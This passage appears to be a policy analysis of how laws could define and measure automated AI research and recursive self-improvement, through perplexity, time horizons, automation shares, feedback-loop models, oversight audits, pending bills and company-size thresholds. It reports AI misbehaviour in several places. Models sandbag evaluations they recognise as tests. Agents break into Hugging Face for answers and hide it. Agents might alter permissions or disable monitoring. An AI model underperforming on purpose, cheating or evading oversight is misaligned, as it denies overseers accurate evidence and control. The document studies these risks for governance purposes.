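A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A statute that covered models scoring above 90% on a named benchmark would eventually cover ordinary coding assistants as well as outstanding research agents.

Testers can write harder tasks, but long ones are expensive because testers need to know how long they take people. If three experts attempt each of 100 40-hour tasks, they need 12,000 hours, which costs $1.2 million at $100 an hour. If horizons double every four months, the tasks would have to be eight times as long a year later, or about two months of full-time work each. AI companies might make the tasks obsolete before people finish attempting them.

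In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure that is less likely to saturate soon. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text or code, so lower values are better. Its logarithm is the loss in scaling laws. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

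If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it about 47%. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 50%, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

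Developers can measure perplexity during pre-training, before anyone has built an agent from the model, but as a definition of research ability it has some of the same faults as training compute. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Companies also use different training data and test sets. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes scores hard to compare.

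OpenAI's test set comes from its own private code, so a regulator would need a shared set that every developer kept out of its training data. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity "alongside other evaluations". To measure research ability, a regulator would have to rely mainly on those other evaluations.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show everything it can do. Testers choose the scaffold, tools, instructions and number of attempts, and sometimes give the model extra training. If they do this badly, the score understates the model's ability.

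Suppose a law covers models that complete at least half of a set of research tasks. A company's model completes 30% of the tasks in a simple scaffold and 55% in the scaffold the company's engineers use. The company can truthfully report the first result and keep the model from being covered. The company may not intend to mislead anyone, since building a good scaffold takes time and the evaluation team may be in a hurry.

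The EU Code asks providers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. A statute could be more specific and require developers to test a model with the strongest scaffold and largest inference budget they use in their own research. An inspector could then compare the test setup with the developer's research practice. The test would still miss later improvements, so developers would have to repeat it when their tools changed substantially.

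### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's framework uses the term "sandbagging" for cases where a model's responses to an evaluation differ significantly from its performance under real conditions. If the law defines regulated systems by capability, a model could stay below the legal threshold by deliberately performing badly on the tests.

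Imagine a model that could complete 60% of a set of tasks but recognises half of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It would score 30%. More attempts wouldn't correct this underestimate, because the model would keep failing the tasks it recognised. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using tasks from a company's real research, but the company is least willing to share those.

Cheating has the opposite effect and raises the score. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. An evaluation can therefore overestimate one model and underestimate another. Pachocki expects the problem to get worse as models become more aware of when developers are testing or training them.

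Under OpenAI's framework, testers who can't prevent sandbagging should use a conservative upper bound on the model's score. If a model succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts and 15 of its failures looked deliberate, the upper bound would count those 15 as successes, for a score of 55%. This works only if testers can recognise deliberate failures, and a capable model might make its failures look natural.

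### Acting without an exact measurement

A law can avoid some of these difficulties if its duties start when a model might be able to do AI research, rather than when that ability is proven. OpenAI has already used this kind of conservative trigger for the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

After the Hugging Face breach, experts couldn't agree whether the model responsible had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and one expert suggested that a model might have to exploit a more serious flaw to qualify. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if this attack didn't reach the Critical level, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

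In early August, OpenAI took a different approach to Astra, a model then in development, by tightening controls before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical level. It announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had done so. It then paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and added monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had used the same approach for biology in 2025. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

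A statute could do the same for AI research. If any credible scoring method put a model above 40 hours, its developer would have to follow certain rules until it showed that the model was below that threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol would be covered immediately, because two of METR's three readings are above 40 hours. Developers would also have a good reason to fund better tests, since uncertainty would count against them.

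The weakness of this approach is that worse tests bring more models under the law. Once the available tasks are too easy for the models, nobody can use them to rule out much about what any model can do. That is tolerable if the first duties are modest, such as secure storage, monitoring and further testing. It would be much harder to justify banning a model on the same evidence. OpenAI made this distinction with Astra when it paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements.

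Moran's bill shows one way to keep the first duty light. Governments couldn't use the reports to regulate a developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. A company would therefore risk less by reporting a doubtful case. But this protection would also prevent a regulator from using the reports to justify stricter duties for that company.

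A duty to test needs even less precision. The law could require every developer above a compute threshold to test its models for research ability every three months, using its best scaffold. Once a model's horizon passed 10 hours, the developer would have to test more thoroughly. If horizons double every four months, a model line that reaches 10 hours will reach 40 about eight months later, which gives the regulator time to prepare. If the first measurement is only half the true horizon, the regulator still has about four months.

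Fist and colleagues also want thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and want governments to prepare in advance. But they would require companies to disclose only information about risk management, leaving them free to decide whether to publish most information about their progress in automating research. Legislators could then lack the results they need to choose a threshold. Confidential reports to a regulator would be a reasonable compromise, since the regulator needs the results more than the public does.

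## Defining the activity by how much of the research AI does

A capability criterion treats a model the same whether or not anyone uses it for research. One company might use an excellent research agent only to answer customers' questions, while a competitor hands most of its research to ten thousand copies of a weaker model. An activity criterion depends on what a developer does with its AI, so it would cover only the competitor.

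Legislators could cover a developer when AI does more than a set share of its research, speeds that research up by more than a set factor, or works without a specified form of human involvement. These measures can give very different results for the same laboratory.

### The share of the work

Code is the easiest part of research to count, because software companies record every change to their programs and who made it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put its own figure at more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. Merged code has been accepted into the company's shared codebase, so the figure leaves out drafts and abandoned attempts.

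AI can do 80% of the work in a research project without making the project five times as fast. If a project used to take a team 100 hours and AI now writes 90% of the code, the project could still take far more than 10 hours, because writing code was only part of the work.

| Step | Hours before | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | 20 | 18 |
| Writing code | 25 | 5 |
| Reviewing and fixing code | 15 | 20 |
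| Waiting for experiments to finish | 30 | 30 |
| Interpreting results | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

The team now works only 1.22 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 77 hours. Even if every other step took no time, the 30 hours of waiting would limit the speed-up to 3.3 times, unless the team could run shorter or fewer experiments. Reviewing takes longer than before because there is more code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

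AI could also contribute a negligible share of the code and still produce a major research result. For example, an agent might propose a ten-line change to a training method that halves the compute a model needs. Companies could also adjust the share fairly easily. If AI wrote 9,000 of 10,000 new lines and the legal limit were 85%, the company could have people paste in another 1,000 lines of routine code to bring the share down to 82%.

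Anthropic also publishes an index of research tasks, which is closer to what a legislator would want to know. It uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, described earlier. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4, where a person still supervises and approves the work. More than 90% of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made these ratings.

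A statute that covered companies where AI does "half of the research" would therefore cover Anthropic if collaboration counted, but not if AI had to lead. The drafter would also have to say how to weight the tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 tasks out of 100, each of which would take a person two hours, and people lead the other 74, which take 20 hours each. AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. Weighting by hours seems better, but it requires someone to estimate how long the AI's tasks would have taken a person.

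The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also means a company could go from well below a legal limit to well above it between two annual reports. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which publishes similar measurements, has proposed a level at which its own figures would trigger limits.

### The speed-up

A speed-up factor compares how long research takes with AI to how long it would take without it. Legislators care about this more directly than about shares, but they would have to specify what is getting faster. In the example above, writing code became five times as fast and the whole project 1.22 times as fast. The rate at which the company's models improve might increase by even less if it only has enough chips to run the same number of large experiments as before.

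Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, although the November prospectus described earlier said its doubling threshold had been met, partly because of models it expects to build. METR estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, just short of a doubling. If a statute set the threshold at two, a 6% error in that estimate would be enough to change whether the law applied.

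Part of any acceleration may come from something other than AI. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as they did two years ago, and its new chips alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast. If the two effects multiply, AI contributed a factor of only 1.33. To measure this, a company could withhold AI from a random selection of tasks and compare how long tasks took with and without it. This would work for tasks that take a day or a week, but no company would withhold AI from half its researchers for a year to measure the effect on its next model's release date.

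Requiring a speed-up to be "sustained" delays regulation. If the law applied only after research had run at twice the old pace for six months, the company would already have made what used to be a year's progress. Bodkin and colleagues describe proposals by Chan and others to track automation through research tests, gains in compute efficiency and staff surveys, but object that all of these lag behind the automation. They also ask what value of such a measure would indicate excessive risk, and nobody has a good answer yet.

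### Whether the loop sustains itself

Some of the risk depends on whether gains feed on themselves, which neither a share nor a speed-up shows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* proposes a reproduction number for this, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases. If each infected person infects more than one other, an outbreak grows, and if fewer than one, it dies out. For AI research, the formula is:

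R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if the company could use all of it. A fraction χ of that benefit reaches the next system after testing, review and training. The last term, σ, is how much harder each gain makes further progress.

Suppose an advance could raise research productivity by 10%, but only 60% of the benefit reaches the next system, so the real increase is 6%. The same advance uses up some easy discoveries and makes further progress 8% harder. R is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, and the effect of the advance fades over successive development cycles. If the company improves its testing so that 90% of the benefit gets through, R rises to about 1.13 and gains start to amplify themselves, even though the model hasn't changed.

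Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related condition for self-sustaining acceleration, also with a threshold of 1. They express it in elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%.

*Recursive Criticality* simulates how different values of R could affect the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and then of superintelligence. The highest values of R in the table follow from the paper's formula and settings.

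| Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The simulations aren't forecasts, since the 24 years come from a survey of experts and most of the other settings are illustrative. But they show why R = 1 would be an awkward legal threshold. When R never exceeds 0.18, the law would never apply, yet superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback. In the next row, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI. A company would come under the law for a while and then leave it, even though its system had become more capable.

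Measuring R is a bigger problem. Existing tests don't isolate how much a gain in research ability raises later productivity, and nobody has direct estimates of *a* or σ. A company's growth rate can't be used instead, because more chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R in the basic model, and a loop that has just passed 1 looks much like ordinary acceleration at first. If a regulator estimated R at 1.1 but could be wrong by 20% about both the benefit and the difficulty, the true value could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.65, which is too wide a range to justify a court closing a research programme.

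The loop may span several companies. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and use each other's tools, so a gain at one laboratory raises productivity at others. If two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7, and each passes on enough of its gains to add 0.4 to the other, together they have an R of 1.1, although neither would sustain a loop alone. A statute that applied the threshold to each company separately would cover neither.

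For these reasons, the reproduction number is more useful for deciding what governments should measure than for defining who has to obey a law. A regulator could ask companies how long a research gain takes to reach their next model, and what share of AI-generated ideas passes testing, without combining the answers into a single number for legal use.

### "Self-improving"

A definition in plain words can cover ordinary software, though it may look easier to legislate than a formula. Before training a model, developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how large each adjustment to the parameters should be. For many years they have used programs that train perhaps 200 small models with different settings, compare their scores and keep the best. Such a program counts as "self-improving AI" on a loose reading, because it produces a better AI model and nobody looks at most of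 the runs.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) offers a way to exclude the search program. The paper distinguishes local improvement, which lasts for only one task; persistent adaptation, which carries over into later work; and recursive development, which changes the procedures that produce future updates. The search program finds better settings but doesn't change how it searches, so it doesn't count as recursive development. An agent that rewrites the search method and uses the new method for every later model would qualify.

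*ReSI* (2026) summarises a similar distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He separates mere self-modification, improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better at optimising the versions after it. A spam filter that retrains itself every night on newly reported messages falls into the second category, because it gets better at catching spam but no better at building spam filters.

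These distinctions would exclude many harmless cases, but they don't measure danger. *ReSI* also describes AIDE², a system in which each accepted rewrite of a research agent becomes the agent that the next round edits. AIDE² would fit even a strict definition, and so might a student's copy of it running on one computer. *The Ungovernable Machine* (Stanford Law School, 2026) similarly notes that software firms of any size can use tools such as Claude Code to run recursive loops that maintain and extend their own code. A statute would also need a condition about scale, such as how much compute the loop uses.

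The word "self" causes the opposite error. A company that uses agents running on one model to design and train a different model could argue that nothing has improved itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* avoids this by treating recursive improvement as a process that can involve many agents, people and machines, rather than one AI rewriting itself. A legal definition should do the same and refer to AI helping to develop a successor system, whether or not the two share any parameters.

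The term causes more problems when it is left undefined, as in Representative Brad Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The amendment would extend a legal term to AI processes that "may possess" at least one indicator of "ambition". The indicators include "recursively self-improving AI", hacking and deception. A lawyer could argue about whether a program that tunes hyperparameters "may possess" one of them, even though it has no ambition in any ordinary sense.

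### "Fully automated"

A definition that requires research to be automated in every respect can be almost impossible to satisfy, because people still choose a company's goals, pay for its chips and can turn them off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* calls recursive self-improvement "autonomous" only when systems do much of the work of finding, testing and adopting improvements with limited human direction. It adds that the degree and place of human involvement must be specified.

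If a statute covers "fully automated" AI research without defining the term, a company can avoid it by having an employee approve the AI's work. Suppose agents propose 500 experiments, run them, interpret the results and write the next training program, and an employee then presses "approve" without opening the files. The company could say that the process was only partly automated because a person made the final decision. Hyperparameter search might fit the term better, because nobody intervenes between starting the search and collecting the answer.

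Drafters could instead list the decisions that matter, such as choosing the next experiment, accepting its result, changing the training method and starting a large run. The law could then treat a decision as automated if AI makes it and no person examines the reasons before it takes effect. Hyperparameter search would automate one small decision on this list and leave the rest to people. The research programme that has an employee approve its work would automate all four, because the employee does not examine the reasons.

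However, more automation doesn't necessarily mean a stronger feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality* points out that a highly autonomous process may contribute little to the next system if its results fail testing, while people who check and use AI's contributions efficiently can carry most of the value of those contributions into the next system. A law that applied only to full automation could miss a company that relies on such people, even though it might be making faster progress. Such a law would be reasonable if legislators mainly feared losing control, but not if they mainly feared rapid progress.

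### "Meaningful human oversight"

Many people would rather require a human in the process than ban automation. In 2024, scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that people must give "explicit human approval and assistance" before an AI system copies or improves itself. An employee who presses "approve" gives explicit approval, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that this approval means nothing if the person doesn't understand the work.

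People have less and less time to understand the work AI does. If agents submit 400 changes a day to one researcher, she has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, puts Anthropic at a stage of adoption where people manage agents only by exception. At the next stage he describes, hundreds or thousands of agents run, and Claude starts most of them. Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the volume of code grew.

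The usual measurements don't reveal this problem. Anthropic's definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. A company can report how often people step in, but a person may step in because a program crashed, without knowing how it works. A person who reads everything carefully and finds nothing wrong never steps in, so a low rate could mean that the AI's work is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

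Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding test, the comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible for it. They must answer without AI's help, as in a doctoral oral exam. Together they must show a thorough understanding of the research's design and of how the code behaves, and good familiarity with the main findings. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it. Repeated failures can lead to releases being withdrawn.

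The audit doesn't require people to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. This limits any legal duty to understand, since researchers may know exactly what a training program does and still have little idea what behaviors the resulting model has learned.

European law already has a mild version of such a duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, although, as Bodkin and colleagues note, the Act doesn't specify well how much they must understand. In a statute on automated research, "meaningful" would be much easier to apply if it meant three things a court can examine: the reviewer had enough time and information, could explain the work without assistance, and had the power to stop it. For hyperparameter search,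 one engineer who understood the search range and the scoring method could easily meet that standard, and nobody would need to review all 200 runs.

### A ban and a monitoring bill

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced in September 2026 that he planned to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes the summary Khanna gave to the broadcaster CNBC. The bill would outlaw recursive self-improvement and any model that, on its own, alters its core objectives or the controls that contain it or shut it down. Developers could do such work only with a new agency's approval, once federal safeguards were in place. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal penalties.

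The first part of the ban raises the same difficulties as the term "self-improving". IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that Khanna described the target as "AI that can train itself" and thinks nobody can build it yet. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If a judge adopted Amodei's meaning, the ban would stop work that leading companies do every day, but under Khanna's meaning, a company might comply by having an employee start each training run. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes the target as AI that improves itself and changes its objectives "without human input", a definition that companies could avoid in the same way.

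The part about containment and shutdown controls is much better. An inspector can establish whether an agent changed its own access permissions or turned off a monitoring program, because these are specific events that leave records. The prohibition would apply whether the agent worked on AI research or on a billing system. It wouldn't limit the speed of research, but it would address one of the worst things an agent could do while doing research.

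According to IANS, Khanna also said the Sanders-Casar bill would specifically target recursive self-improvement. Neither definition in the bill's published summary mentions AI research.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act needs far less precision because it would only collect information. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in August 2026. Whitesides' office describes three provisions in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can develop later ones. It could request companies' internal figures, including estimates of work "completed without human review" and the methods behind them. Its pre-deployment tests would also have to cover models' ability to do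 AI research.

Asking for the methods is sensible because companies can count a share in many ways. The phrase "without human review" is weaker. If a company makes 10,000 changes in a month and an employee approves 9,500 of them with barely a glance, it could report that only 5% went unreviewed. CAISI would learn more by also asking how long reviewers spent on each change and how many they rejected.

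Harrigan's office said that participation in the testing would remain voluntary and that the bill would create no new mandates, according to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology. CAISI would therefore learn the most about companies willing to share information. The bill could still help legislators by producing several years of comparable figures before anyone has to choose a legal threshold. In June 2026, a frontier developer similarly proposed in a policy blueprint that CAISI become the government's leading institution for measuring recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

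### Speed limits

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, goes beyond monitoring automated research. It combines limits on capability growth and development inputs with levels of human oversight. A regulator would need different information about the company for each kind of control.

A bound on capability growth would address the danger most directly. Suppose a regulator allowed a company's models to double their time horizon no more than once every six months. The company would know whether it had complied only after it had trained and tested the next model. The test would also have to measure the change accurately. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating, and a range that wide would make the bound unenforceable. A growth bound is perhaps more useful as a signal to slow down than as a rule enforced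 with fines.

A limit on inputs is easier to obey because a company can plan its compute in advance. If AI-directed research were limited to 20% of a company's chips, the company could enforce the limit with its scheduling software. But methods improve, and if research agents became three times as efficient in a year, the company could do three times as much automated research within the same limit. It could also expand its automated research by buying more chips for other work, because the limit is a percentage of the total.

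A regulator could set levels of human oversight according to risk. It might let agents tune hyperparameters with only occasional checks, require a person to understand any change to the training method, and require senior staff to approve the start of a large run. These levels would match the structure of research more closely than a single rule, but they would have little effect unless the law also specified what the person overseeing the work had to know.

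On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation with a different limit. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Bodkin and colleagues say that a proposal by Lifland and others includes a similar mandatory lag and a cap on compute for research into AI capabilities.

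The mathematics in *Recursive Criticality* suggests that a waiting period wouldn't change R, so a loop that amplified itself before the law would still do so afterwards. But the wait would limit how fast the gains could grow. When research is very fast, the time an extra gain takes to double approaches *T* × ln 2 / ln R, where *T* is the time a gain takes to return as better research. If R is 1.5 and *T* is six months, the doubling time is about ten months. Adding a 90-day wait to *T* would lengthen the doubling time to about 15 months. The real effect could be smaller, because companies might use the wait for tests they would have run anyway.

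The wait would put a company at a noticeable but not crippling disadvantage. If time horizons double every four months, a 60-day-old model has about 71% of a new model's time horizon, and a 90-day-old one has about 59%. The law would have to define when a model counts as new. Otherwise, a company that updated its research model every week could claim that each version was only a small change to one that had already completed its wait.

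A waiting period also avoids most of the problems with shares and speed-ups. The regulator needs to know when the company finished the model and when research agents began to use it, and the company's records contain both dates. A ban on "using" the model to develop a successor would still have to define "using". An engineer who asked the new model to explain an error message would technically be using it that way, so the rule should probably apply only to agents that can change training code or start experiments.

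Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* accepts that governments currently rely on faith in the laboratories, but it opposes imposing standards on frontier models and automated research for now because it doubts that policymakers could design them well. The problems with the terms discussed above support some of that doubt, though they weigh more heavily against Khanna's ban than against a rule based on dates and logged permissions.

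### Sorting activities and redirecting research

Several organisations are trying to classify the activities before anyone attaches duties to them. Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement. They also identify three figures that the industry doesn't systematically report: the share of research that AI has automated, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

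The best measure for a statute is probably the share of a company's compute used for experiments that AI agents designed and started, because companies already track who uses their chips. Where the ideas came from is better evidence of whether AI is driving progress, but it is much harder to establish. For example, if an agent lists ten possible changes, a researcher combines two of them and another agent makes the combination work, nobody can say objectively whose idea it was.

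When the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy nonprofit, launched its initiative on recursive self-improvement, its staff noted that nobody had agreed on which signals should trigger closer monitoring. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. It makes sense to look at configurations because permissions can matter more than the model. An agent that can only read old experiments is much less worrying than the same agent with permission to change training code and start runs.

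The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* also plans what it calls escalation pathways. A law could use such a pathway instead of a single threshold. A company might have to notify a regulator when its agents first gained permission to start experiments, and also pass comprehension audits once they could change the training method. A company wrongly classified at the first step would then have to file a report, but would not lose its research programme.

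Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would use thresholds to change what companies work on. If automated research passed a level likely to pose severe risks, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They prefer this to broad measures such as a ban on new data centres. They aren't certain that slowing research would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend preparations that would impose little burden if the risk never appeared.

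Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for automated research and uses 8,000 of them to look for better training methods. After passing the threshold, it might move 4,000 of those chips to improving its monitoring of agents and helping hospitals use its current models. The share of its research done by AI might not fall, even though the research most likely to strengthen the loop would have half as much compute.

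Someone would still have to decide which research was risky, and the exemption for safety research discussed earlier shows how hard that can be. The company also has an incentive to call its favourite projects safety work. A regulator could reduce that problem by checking how the results are used. If a method developed on chips assigned to safety research appears in the next model's training program and makes the model more capable, the compute that produced it should count as capability research.

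## Defining the developer by revenue and spending

A developer criterion covers a company because of its size, so nobody has to classify its models or research before the law applies. The usual measures of size are revenue and spending on AI research.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They compare AI developers with banks, which provide their services continuously. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms according to characteristics such as their size. Drug law can instead approve each product separately, because a manufacturer can rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory.

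Some of the dangers that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method that a company guarded badly, or a poorly vetted employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might also own a powerful agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with it, and the two could be dangerous only in combination. A law that regulates models above a compute threshold could miss all three cases.

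Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a company's size is easier to follow than the properties of its models. They expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the technology, and in ways that legislators without technical training can understand more easily. A law that covers only models with dangerous abilities gives companies a reason not to look for those abilities. A size test also avoids this incentive, because a company's size doesn't depend on what it finds in its models.

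Their argument is mainly about whom the law should cover. They don't choose the duties it should impose, which could range from publishing a few documents to undergoing constant inspections, as nuclear power plants do.

### Why size suits automated research

Suppose a company's largest model, trained with more than the American threshold of 10^26 operations, invents a far more efficient design for AI models. The company uses the design to train a successor with only 5 × 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a compute-based law should cover the successor because a covered model helped invent its design. If it did, a regulator would have to decide what happens when people did half of the inventing, and whether the law also covers whatever the successor designs. A company-size test avoids these questions because the company is covered throughout.

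A size test also makes it less important to define a "new" model, which is difficult when a company updates its research agents every week. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report at regular intervals on major new abilities in any system they are training, storing or deploying. Companies would also report major decisions between those dates. The reports would cover models that never leave the company.

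Research spending also includes work that a count of training compute leaves out. In the earlier example, a start-up trained a mid-sized model for $8 million and then spent $216 million running a million copies of it for 90 days. Running those copies on AI research for a full year would cost about $876 million. The start-up would pass $1 billion in total spending after about 14 months, although its model took only 6 × 10^24 operations to train.

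A company's size doesn't show how much of its research it has automated, so the duties the law imposes would still have to refer to automated research. For example, the law could require every covered company to report how much compute its agents use for experiments.

### The figures in use

California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That total includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under the same control, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions.

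The FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill, sets thresholds for both revenue and spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a "large" frontier developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Both tiers include affiliates and apply only to companies that also meet the bill's compute test. The July figures are the latest in statutory language, since Trahan's revision still had no bill text in late November.

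The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, register with the government, pay for an annual audit and report catastrophic risks from internal use. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill would focus on a handful of companies and spare start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

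Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, provided that its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. An earlier Anthropic proposal set the revenue threshold at about $100 million and counted capital spending as well as research spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

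Two other proposals rely on spending alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan give sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball's (2025) draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require safety frameworks from developers that have spent at least $1 billion over 36 months.

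The last column of the table describes a laboratory that has spent $2 billion a year for three years, has no revenue or affiliates, and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Text | Size test | Compute test | Laboratory with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developer | Over $500 million revenue a year | 10^26 | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spending in 36 months | 10^26 | Not covered |
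| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spending in 36 months | 10^26 | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion research spending a year | 10^25 | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Over $1 billion research spending in a year, past or planned | None | Covered |
| Ball's draft | At least $1 billion research spending in 36 months | None | Covered |

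A $1 billion spending threshold is much easier to meet over 36 months than over one year. A company that spends $400 million a year on AI research would meet Ball's spending test and the FRONTIER Act's spending test for large developers, but neither of the annual tests.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as putting the framework's ideas into legislation. The summary gives the framework's revenue-or-spending rule but doesn't confirm that the bill uses the same figures.

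The framework lists automated research among its four main risks, but only in areas that could increase the other three: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the bill, the government could ask a judge to block a model only because of those three risks. A company large enough to be covered could therefore automate nearly all its research without giving the government grounds to intervene, unless the work created an imminent danger of one of those three kinds.

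Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad", according to the blog thezvi. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly, objected that it was weaker than existing state laws on internal use, among other things. Evidently, people who agree on covering large companies can still disagree about what those companies should have to do.

### Laboratories with nothing to sell

A company that wants to automate AI research may not need customers for years, because investors can pay for its chips in the hope that its research agents will eventually produce something valuable. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test covers the company during these years, when its research may be most dangerous.

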